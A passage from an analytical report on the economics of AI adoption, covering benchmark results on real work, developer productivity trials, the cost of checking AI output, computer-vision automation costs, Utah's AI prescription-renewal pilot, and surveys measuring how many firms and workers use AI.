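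Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, the same problem that led the Center for AI Safety to add a critic.

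GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this round, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. Yet they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows with the previous versions how a combined score can hide differences. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, partly because of a record score in mathematics, but behind it in software engineering. Those two had nonetheless scored the same on Epoch's work in October, so a close result on the index is little evidence of the size of the gap in practice.

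The ranking of models also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPx but well behind it in Epoch's results, which come from one small organisation that does mostly research and writing. A firm choosing between the two would learn more from trying both on a few of its own tasks than from either result.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

All of these tests use tasks selected in advance. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) instead looks at what OpenAI's researchers give coding agents to do in their daily work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including the people who build its infrastructure.

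EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The type of task made an even larger difference than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of task belong to the same job. Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble in a stream of measurements, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, which may be why agents succeed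 at it less often.

The rise since March may reflect both better agents and changes in which tasks researchers give them, as OpenAI acknowledges. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, and understate it if they now delegate harder tasks. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier decides whether a task succeeded, and the company leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index shows why the use of an AI classifier matters, although it is often easier to tell whether code runs than whether a client would like a drawing.

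From roughly February to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents can still be valuable when they need help. In the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone.

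### Whether AI makes skilled people faster

An AI's success rate when working alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person who works with it. METR tested this in 2025 with a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

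In a METR study, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The models of the time did well on coding benchmarks, but these developers already knew their code and its unwritten standards. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and fixing the rest. The uncertainty range was 2% to 39% longer, and METR did not claim that the result held for less experienced developers or unfamiliar code.

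METR's later data suggest a speedup instead. It began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are presumably the tasks where it helps most. METR is redesigning the experiment.

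Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them therefore need other evidence to support them, which may be the trial's most lasting lesson.

### How much of the gap is missing capability

AI still falls far short on tasks that people would hand over to it completely. The best agent fails to match the professional on almost 59% of the Remote Labor Index, and agents at OpenAI need help with, or fail at, more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The shortfall looked far smaller in GDPval scores from early 2026. Many employers who have not replaced a whole piece of work with AI are therefore probably right that it cannot yet do the work reliably, even if it scores well on tests.

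The shortfall explains much less of the gap for work that people do with AI. An unfinished draft or a half-correct analysis can still save time, as the OpenAI researchers' answers suggest. Use also varies widely among workers who do the same task, which suggests that missing capability is not the main reason for low use. No study has yet reliably measured how much of the gap it explains, and the share would differ between a video editor and an accountant.

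The part of the gap that does come from missing capability is shrinking fast. The best agent's failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5% to under 59% in thirteen months, with about two-thirds of that fall coming after July 2026. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. The best score on Epoch's test rose from 65% to about 82% between the October and November rounds. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the company now partly automates that step.

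The pace will probably be uneven. In February, Ho gave even odds that AI would manage his website task by late 2027, the publishing chore by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028. He found the article easier than the website but expected it to take AI longer, partly because good writing is hard to measure and so hard to train for. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder for a manager to spot before the work goes out.

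## When using AI on a task pays, and when it is allowed

A model that often fails can still be worth using if someone can spot the failures quickly. A model that seldom fails may not be, if finding the rare failure takes as long as doing the work. For a single task, using AI pays when

running cost + checking cost + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work) + expected cost of uncaught errors < cost of doing the task by hand

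Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs her firm $40. A run of the model costs $1, and she checks the output in ten minutes. One time in five the output is useless, and she does the task by hand. If she catches every error, the task costs $15.67 on average with AI. Now suppose checking takes forty minutes and the model fails three times in ten. The average cost rises to $39.67, almost as much as without AI.

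| All figures invented | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Checking | $6.67 | $26.67 |
| Redoing failures | $8.00 (20% of $40) | $12.00 (30% of $40) |
| Total with AI | $15.67 | $39.67 |
| Saving compared with $40 by hand | $24.33 | $0.33 |

The checking time matters more here than the failure rate. The model could fail about 81% of the time before the firm lost money with the ten-minute check, but only about 31% of the time with the forty-minute check. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers keep giving agents long tasks, although the agents often fail or need help.

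The example leaves out the time the employee spends writing instructions. Ten minutes of that would cost as much as the quick check. On the other hand, the example treats a failed draft as worthless, though parts of it are often useful.

Setup also costs money, since someone may have to connect the model to the firm's files, write standing instructions and test the results. If setup costs $2,000 and each use saves $24.33, the firm breaks even after 83 uses. It would save about $1,217 over 50 uses and $12,165 over 500, before subtracting the setup cost. In the slow-to-check case, it would need 6,000 uses to break even.

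### What checking costs on real tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval. The average task in their published set cost $361 by hand and took an expert 404 minutes. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, or $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's work outright, not counting ties, in 39% of comparisons. If an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes everything that is not better than the human version, the average cost is

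$1 + $86 + (0.61 × $361) = about $307

Including the cost of reviewing its work and redoing bad results, GPT-5 was 1.18 times cheaper than working by hand. Without those costs, it would have been 474 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, cost more than working by hand. Asking again after a bad result lowered the cost with GPT-5 but raised it with GPT-4o, since every new attempt needed another review.

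The calculation probably underestimates the savings from GPT-5, because it assumes that every output that did not win must be redone from scratch. Other experts who rated the losing outputs most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the outputs rated that low, at most 18% of tasks would need redoing, and the work would be about 2.4 times cheaper than doing it by hand. GPT-5.4's score of 83%, which includes ties, gives about the same result if the cost of a review has not changed.

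Better models can't raise these savings indefinitely. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup on GDPval even if every output were good. Only faster review could raise that limit. The limit is somewhat higher in firms where a supervisor reviews all work anyway, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

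Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become the main constraint on its economic value. More computing power keeps making the work cheaper to produce, but checking it takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits GDPval, where producing an output cost under a dollar and reviewing it cost $86.

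AI could do the checking, but Catalini and his co-authors warn that two AI systems may share blind spots. The overly lenient AI judge on the Remote Labor Index is a reason to take that warning seriously. Some checks don't depend on another AI's judgment, though. A program passes a test or fails it, and a reader can confirm a figure in seconds by following a link to its source.

### Errors that nobody catches

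So far the calculation has assumed that the employee finds every mistake. Lijo describes two analysts who each use AI to write a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it unchecked and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far more productive, but her brief still has two wrong figures that someone else will have to deal with.

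Nobody can set one price for an error that suits all work, so Lijo instead calculates the price at which AI stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = saving per task ÷ extra uncaught errors per task

Only extra errors count, because people make mistakes too. In the quick-to-check example, if using AI lets through two more errors per hundred tasks than working by hand, the break-even cost per error is $24.33 ÷ 0.02, or about $1,217. Using AI would then be worthwhile for an internal memo but probably not for a tax return. On GDPval, GPT-5 saved about $54 per task, so one extra error per hundred tasks would cancel the saving if the error cost more than $5,400. Patwardhan and colleagues left such losses out of their figures, although raters called about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

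How long someone should check depends on how often the model is wrong and how much an error costs. In Lijo's model, checking pays only when

error rate > average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an uncaught error − cost of repairing a caught one)

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with an uncaught one takes 600, checking is worthwhile only when the model's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A sensible worker would spend about 12 minutes checking each output of a model that errs 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it errs 1% of the time.

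As long as the model's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who checks the right amount ends up with the same error rate in her finished work however good the model is. She spends less time checking a better model's drafts, so she works faster but not more accurately. The exact result depends on simple assumptions, including that a draft contains at most one serious error, and under other assumptions the final error rate rises or falls somewhat as the model improves. But a firm that buys a better model to reduce mistakes may well get shorter checks instead.

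Workers also have to know the AI's error rate, and few do. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it let none through. The test involved no people, but people who overestimate a model's accuracy have the same reason to check less.

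The person who decides how much to check may not be the one who bears the losses from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task herself, handing it to AI and checking the result, or handing it over unchecked. She weighs her own effort and losses, while her employer bears the rest. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can spot errors may lead one to do everything by hand and the other to hand everything over. A better AI model can even lower the quality of some people's work, because they find checking no longer worth the effort. Huang and colleagues chose illustrative numbers for most of this, so it is a possible mechanism, not an estimate. It could explain some of the wide variation in AI use among people who do the same tasks.

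### Why scale matters: the case of computer vision

The best-known estimate of how much work it would pay to do with AI concerns computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) picked out 420 vision tasks from O*NET, such as checking trays for missing items. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be, and collected about nine answers per task. They used the accuracy needed and the complexity of the task to estimate the cost of building, running and maintaining a system that could match a worker for five years. They then compared this cost with what firms pay people for time spent on the task.

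At those costs, only 23% of the wages that US businesses pay for vision tasks go to tasks that would be worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all wages in these businesses, so the tasks worth automating account for about 0.4%. About 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one worth automating.

Checking ingredients takes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a small bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each would save around $14,000 a year by automating it. Svanberg and colleagues estimate engineering costs for a typical system at $1,765,000 to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at their 5% discount rate, that comes to about $630,000 a year. A bakery would need about 220 bakers on the same pay to break even, before buying any data or computing power.

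Few firms are large enough for this. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system did each task for the whole economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, because selling a shared system to thousands of firms is slow and expensive, and firms may not want to hand over the images needed to train it.

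The 23% estimate holds up fairly well when its assumptions change. Varying any one cost raised it to 33% at most, and with free data, free computing and a small engineering team it reached 49%. But the main engineering costs come from a single case study, and about 40% of the tasks need more accuracy than any system in the cost data had achieved. The estimate also covers only systems that replace a person on a task, not ones that help.

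*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same authors, models firms that can choose how accurate a system to pay for, with people doing whatever it can't. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice was often to automate only part of a task. For a single firm, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. The two papers measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation had become less attractive.

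Neither percentage transfers easily to language models, although some growth estimates apply the 23% to AI in general. Svanberg and colleagues think the same economics will broadly apply, with two differences. Language models carry over between settings better than vision systems do, so firms need less custom training, and firms already have plenty of text, which is cheaper to collect than images. The provider has also paid to build the model and sells it to everyone, which is closer to the 88% case than to the bakery. Each customer still has to pay to connect the model, instruct it and check its work. Svanberg and colleagues expected progress in general models to slow and leave room for specialised ones, but recent results on tests of real work show no slowdown.

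### Price and missing information

Firms that already use language models don't seem to care much about what each task costs. In September 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of one million exchanges between Claude and customers' own software, which customers pay for by the length of the input and output. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet firms used Claude for them far more. After adjusting for the type of occupation and how people work with Claude on each task, Anthropic found that a task costing 1% more had 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%.

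The decision rule may explain this. In the quick-to-check example, a 10% cut in the price of a run saves ten cents, while a 10% cut in checking time saves 67 cents. But Anthropic calls its estimate preliminary, and it covers only tasks for which firms already use Claude, so it doesn't measure how much work high prices prevent. It also compares different tasks at one time instead of tracking how firms respond to price changes. Long agent jobs also cost more. Each project in the Center for AI Safety's July tests had a budget of $50 to $150, and price probably matters more at that level.

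Anthropic's data suggest that supplying information is a bigger obstacle. An agent changing a piece of software can usually read all the code in one place, but one planning how to keep a major customer would need to know things that only the account managers know. Across tasks, each 1% of extra input went with only 0.38% more output, so doubling the output went with about six times the input. Customers pay for every word they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task needs. Anthropic treats output length as a rough sign of a task's complexity and concludes that firms with scattered records may struggle to use AI for complex work. Part of the pattern could instead arise because models handle very long inputs badly.

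Information therefore affects both the cost of each use and the cost of setup. If an employee has to explain the background every time, the cost of doing so can easily exceed the saving on an hour-long task. If the firm puts its records in order once, it can spread the cost over many uses, but it needs enough uses to justify that expense.

### Comparing AI with the worker who would do the task

The rule also depends on the cost of doing the task by hand, which varies between workers. Suppose a more experienced colleague on the same pay finishes the $40 task in fifteen minutes, at a cost of $10. If she too needs ten minutes to check the output, and the model again fails one time in five, the task costs $9.67 with AI. Her firm saves 33 cents when she uses AI, compared with $24.33 when the slower worker does. Both workers would have the same exposure score.

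*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such comparisons predict adoption better than exposure does. In a representative survey of German employees, linked to workplace data, exposure scores were only weakly related to the AI use that workers reported. The paper also builds an index that compares AI's productivity on a task with the cost of using it, and a worker's productivity with her wage. This index accounts for almost 60% of the differences in adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers.

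The jump from 14% to 60% probably overstates how well the index would predict adoption in a new setting. Lindenlaub and colleagues had no direct data on the user costs of AI for each task, so they inferred them from which tasks workers used AI for. The index therefore contains some of the information it was meant to explain, and the estimated user costs include any deterrent they didn't think of, such as legal risk or a manager's disapproval. Their result still supports the view that low use in an exposed occupation often reflects a reasonable choice.

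### Drug refills: when the law has to change first

For some tasks, the law has to allow the use of AI before its costs matter. For example, Anthropic had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, even though the task has a high exposure rating. Utah has now begun to let an AI system do this. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the programme is the first state-approved one in the US in which AI can legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

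The developer, Doctronic, needed the state's agreement as well as a capable model. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company, provided it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system can renew a drug only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days.

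Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, which came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, so they objected to a recommended renewal in about 6% of all cases. The doctors may have been overcautious in some of those cases. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

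The pilot can hardly have saved doctors much time at that stage, because reviewing the AI's recommendation means checking the patient's record, which is most of the work of authorising a routine refill. It can save them much time only when they stop reviewing every case. The Stanford Law School version of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes safeguards under which doctors review the output for the first 250 patients. By Lijo's method for deciding when to stop checking, even if all 250 reviews had found no errors, the state could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a wrong refill does, which will differ greatly between drugs. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients is also little more than one patient per drug.

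Permission from one part of a government doesn't guarantee support from the rest. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the pilot. Approved companies also get their special rules for only one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a clinic that reorganises its refills around the system can't be sure of keeping it.

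### Radiology and the cost of a signature

Radiology has long looked like an easy target for AI because much of the work is interpreting images. O*NET lists operating the scanner and interpreting its images as a single task, but Svanberg and colleagues split it in two and counted only the interpreting as work for computer vision. They noted in 2024 that some systems already outperformed people at reading CT scans, so accuracy was not the only barrier to automation.

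One obstacle is the number of different systems a hospital might need. Svanberg and colleagues point out that software trained to find broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. Each system has its own fixed costs, and a hospital may not see enough cases of each kind to cover them. A general model that read every type of image well would remove much of this problem.

Even a perfect model saves little time if a hospital, an insurer or the law requires a radiologist to read every scan and sign the report, because checking takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand. AI can still be worth using as a second reader. In Lijo's terms, a slower tool that catches more errors is worthwhile if the errors are serious enough. Suppose a second reading by AI adds two minutes per scan and prevents one missed finding in every 200 scans. Preventing one missed finding then takes 400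 minutes, which is worthwhile if putting it right would take more work than that. A missed cancer would take far more.

How much people check AI's work depends partly on who pays for its mistakes. A radiologist who is liable for every report has good reason to read each scan as carefully as before, even when the software is more accurate than she is. If the software company were liable instead, she could check less, but the company would have to charge for the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect that, as AI makes the work cheap, more of the profit will go to firms willing to guarantee the result and pay when it is wrong. In the decision rule, such a guarantee replaces the unknown cost of uncaught errors with a known fee, which a hospital can compare with what it now pays its radiologists.

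## How many people and firms use AI, and how much

Published estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau's latest figure in early December 2026 was 25% of businesses, while the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites the McKinsey estimate to show how much survey design matters. Surveys differ in whether they count firms or workers, how much weight they give large firms, which uses they include, and whether they ask about the past fortnight or the past year.

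Suppose an economy has ten firms. One employs 91 people and uses AI, and the other nine employ one person each and don't. Thirty people at the large firm use AI. The adoption rate could then mean the 10% of firms that use AI, the 91% of workers whose firm uses it, or the 30% of workers who use it themselves.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but together they employ 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees have 56% of the workers.

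### How the Census question changed

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that take turns answering, so each business is surveyed once every 12 weeks. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and by autumn 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in any business function, and the rate rose to 17.3%.

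Firms had hardly changed what they did in those few weeks. A builder who uses a chatbot to write advertisements would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Plotting both series as a single line therefore shows a false surge in AI use.

AI use has kept growing under the new question, but more slowly. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from Kent Applied, puts the rate at 24.6% by early October 2026, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0%, a rise of nearly eight points in about a year. The share of firms that expect to be using AI within six months is 28.2%. The Bureau's question also covers firms that already use AI, so the expected rise is only about three points, not "another" 28.2% as Lichtenberg writes. Firms may be too cautious in their forecasts, since the current rate is 2.3 points higher than they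 predicted six months ago.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. Willison also writes that the Bureau has come into conflict with a September executive order on "super intelligence", so the survey's wording may change again.

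One weakness of the survey is that only about 10% of businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26, though that was still about 117,000 businesses. Another is that, according to Allen, 10–11% of respondents in late 2025 said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. In a large company, the person who fills in the form may not know whether the marketing department uses it.

Spending data show a much higher rate of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Counting only firms that pay should give a lower rate than also counting firms that use free tools, so the businesses in the spending data probably aren't representative of businesses nationwide.

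### The European comparison

The main European survey, which the EU's statistics office Eurostat coordinates in 32 countries, covers firms with at least ten employees. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about 4% of EU firms, and about 21% of those that use AI, use it in production. These figures imply that roughly 19% of EU firms use AI (4% divided by 21%). More of the AI-using firms, 35%, use it in marketing and sales.

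Like for like, a larger share of firms used AI in the United States than in Europe, 7% against 4%. Europe had seemed to be ahead of the 7% that the old Census question gave for the United States in early 2025, although surveys of workers showed Americans using AI more. The St. Louis economists used the European pattern to estimate how many American firms used AI for any purpose, and got 34% for early 2025 and about 45% for October. When the Census Bureau asked firms a few weeks later, 17% said they did.

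One possible reason is that a list of eight technologies reminds firms of uses they would not otherwise think of as AI. Leaving out the smallest firms, as Eurostat does, makes little difference to the Census results. Another possible reason is that American firms were already answering yes to the old question because of uses outside production. If so, multiplying their answers by a European ratio counted those uses twice. Either way, the American and European rates are not comparable, even with the new question.

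### Asking workers

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of how to weight firms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the polling company Gallup reports that 53% of American employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The share of employees who use AI is therefore about half if occasional use counts, but about one in six if only daily use does. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries.

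The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the 45% that Bick and colleagues reported for May 2026, covers only generative AI. In November 2025 it found that 40.7% of workers used generative AI at work and that 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup's figure for any use that quarter was 46%, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. The surveys agree more closely on daily use, which Gallup put at 10% in August 2025 and 13% in February 2026. They differ mainly over occasional users, whose answers depend on what they remember and which tools they think of as AI.

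It is much harder to say how many people work for an employer that uses AI. Estimates for late 2025 and the turn of the year range from 32% to 78%, even though all of them give more weight to firms with more employees:

- The Census Bureau's new question gives 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found.
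- Kemp's figures imply that 38% of employees in Gallup's poll said their organisation had integrated AI.
- The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives, gives 78%.

Allen thinks the gap between 18% and 78% comes mainly from differences in how the surveys sample and weight firms. But using the Census Bureau's weighted figure closes only 14 of the 60 points, so most of the gap must have other causes. The Atlanta survey counts a firm as using AI if its executive selects any item from a list that includes robotics and machine learning for data processing. The share falls to 54% if only language models count. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever answers the Census Bureau, or feel pressure to appear up to date, as Allen suggests.

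The table shows how the main surveys differ.

| Survey | Who is counted | Weighting | What counts as use | Period asked about | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, old question | US businesses | Each firm equal | Producing goods or services | Last two weeks | About 10% (autumn 2025) |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, new question | US businesses | Each firm equal | Any business function | Last two weeks | 25.0% (latest, reported December 2026) |
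| The same, reweighted | US businesses | By employment | Any business function | Last two weeks | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more employees | Each firm equal | Any of eight technologies, any purpose | Current use | Roughly 19% (2025, derived) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, through executives | By employment | Any listed technology | Current use | 78% (November 2025) |
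| McKinsey | Organisations, through a paid online survey | Not comparable | At least one business function | Current use | 88% (2025) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Each worker equal | Generative AI at work | Any use | 45% (May 2026) |
| Gallup | US employees | Each worker equal | AI in their role | A few times a year or more | 53% (August 2026) |
| Gallup, daily users | US employees | Each worker equal | AI in their role | Every day | 16% (August 2026) |

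The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of businesses that use AI. The worker surveys are better for most questions about productivity, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses AI.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues combined the Atlanta survey with similar ones run by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the four teams put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives. The American and British teams recruit by telephone to confirm respondents' identities and don't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues' main doubt about McKinsey's 88% is that paid online panels can attract people who only pretend to be executives.

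In these surveys, 69% of firms used some form of AI, with 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. These figures are not directly comparable to the Census Bureau's count of firms, because the American figure is weighted by employment and the British survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41% of firms. About 30% used machine learning to process data, and a similar share used AI to create visual content. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and firms with older directors were less likely to. In Britain, the only country with an earlier survey round, the rate rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

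The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. About 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. Use is growing quickly, though. British executives' use rose from 0.9 hours a week in early 2025 to 1.4 hours around the end of the year. American employees, asked the same question, reported 1.8 hours.

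More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected labour productivity, which the survey defined as sales volume per employee. The average estimated effect was a 0.29% gain in productivity and almost no change in employment. In a much larger Census Bureau survey, 95.7% of businesses reported no change in employment because of AI over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease, as Tabarrok notes. One would expect small effects from an hour or two of use a week. But a manager can't easily tell whether sales per employee rose because of AI or because of a new product, so the "no impact" answers may hide many small effects.

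The same executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3% and a 1.2% fall in employment. In a British follow-up question, firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

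These averages depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose from five categories, and Yotzov and colleagues treated an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and an effect of more than 5% as 7.5%. For productivity, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one, so

(0.25 × 2.5%) + (0.12 × 7.5%) = about 1.5%

The few firms that expected a loss bring the forecast productivity gain down to 1.4%. Well over half the total comes from the 12% of firms that expected a large gain, but these firms were not asked how large. If their average gain were 15% instead of the assumed 7.5%, the forecast would be about 2.3%. 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity.

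Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in these surveys have predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts about ordinary business, but weaker evidence for their forecasts about AI, whose effects most of them have yet to see. Employees in the United States disagree with the executives and expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years and to raise productivity by 0.9%. Executives decide on hiring, so their forecast deserves more weight on employment at existing firms. Neither group was asked about jobs at firms that don't exist yet.

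Companies also report limited effects on profit despite wide use of AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share was flat. That is far above the roughly 11% of executives who reported any effect on productivity. The gap may partly reflect the much higher adoption among McKinsey's respondents, and a company can also profit from AI by spending less on suppliers without its own staff producing more. The 37% includes companies where the effect was tiny.

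### How use deepens after adoption

Bonney and colleagues used extra questions in the Census survey to measure how widely firms use AI once they adopt it. Among firms that used AI between November 2025 and early 2026, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production and distribution were among the least common, which helps explain why the Bureau's old question missed so much AI use.

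Workers mainly used generative AI for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%), and 65% of firms limited it to three or fewer tasks. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* explains that some workers use AI without their firm formally adopting it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it for tasks. Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to augment people's work.

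Firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more on it, performed better commercially, but they were also more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts after controlling for those two factors. This suggests that headcount is more likely to fall when a firm builds AI into its operations than when individual workers use it. These are correlations, though, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

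These results describe firms at one moment. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same firms use more AI over time, using records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. The researchers measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

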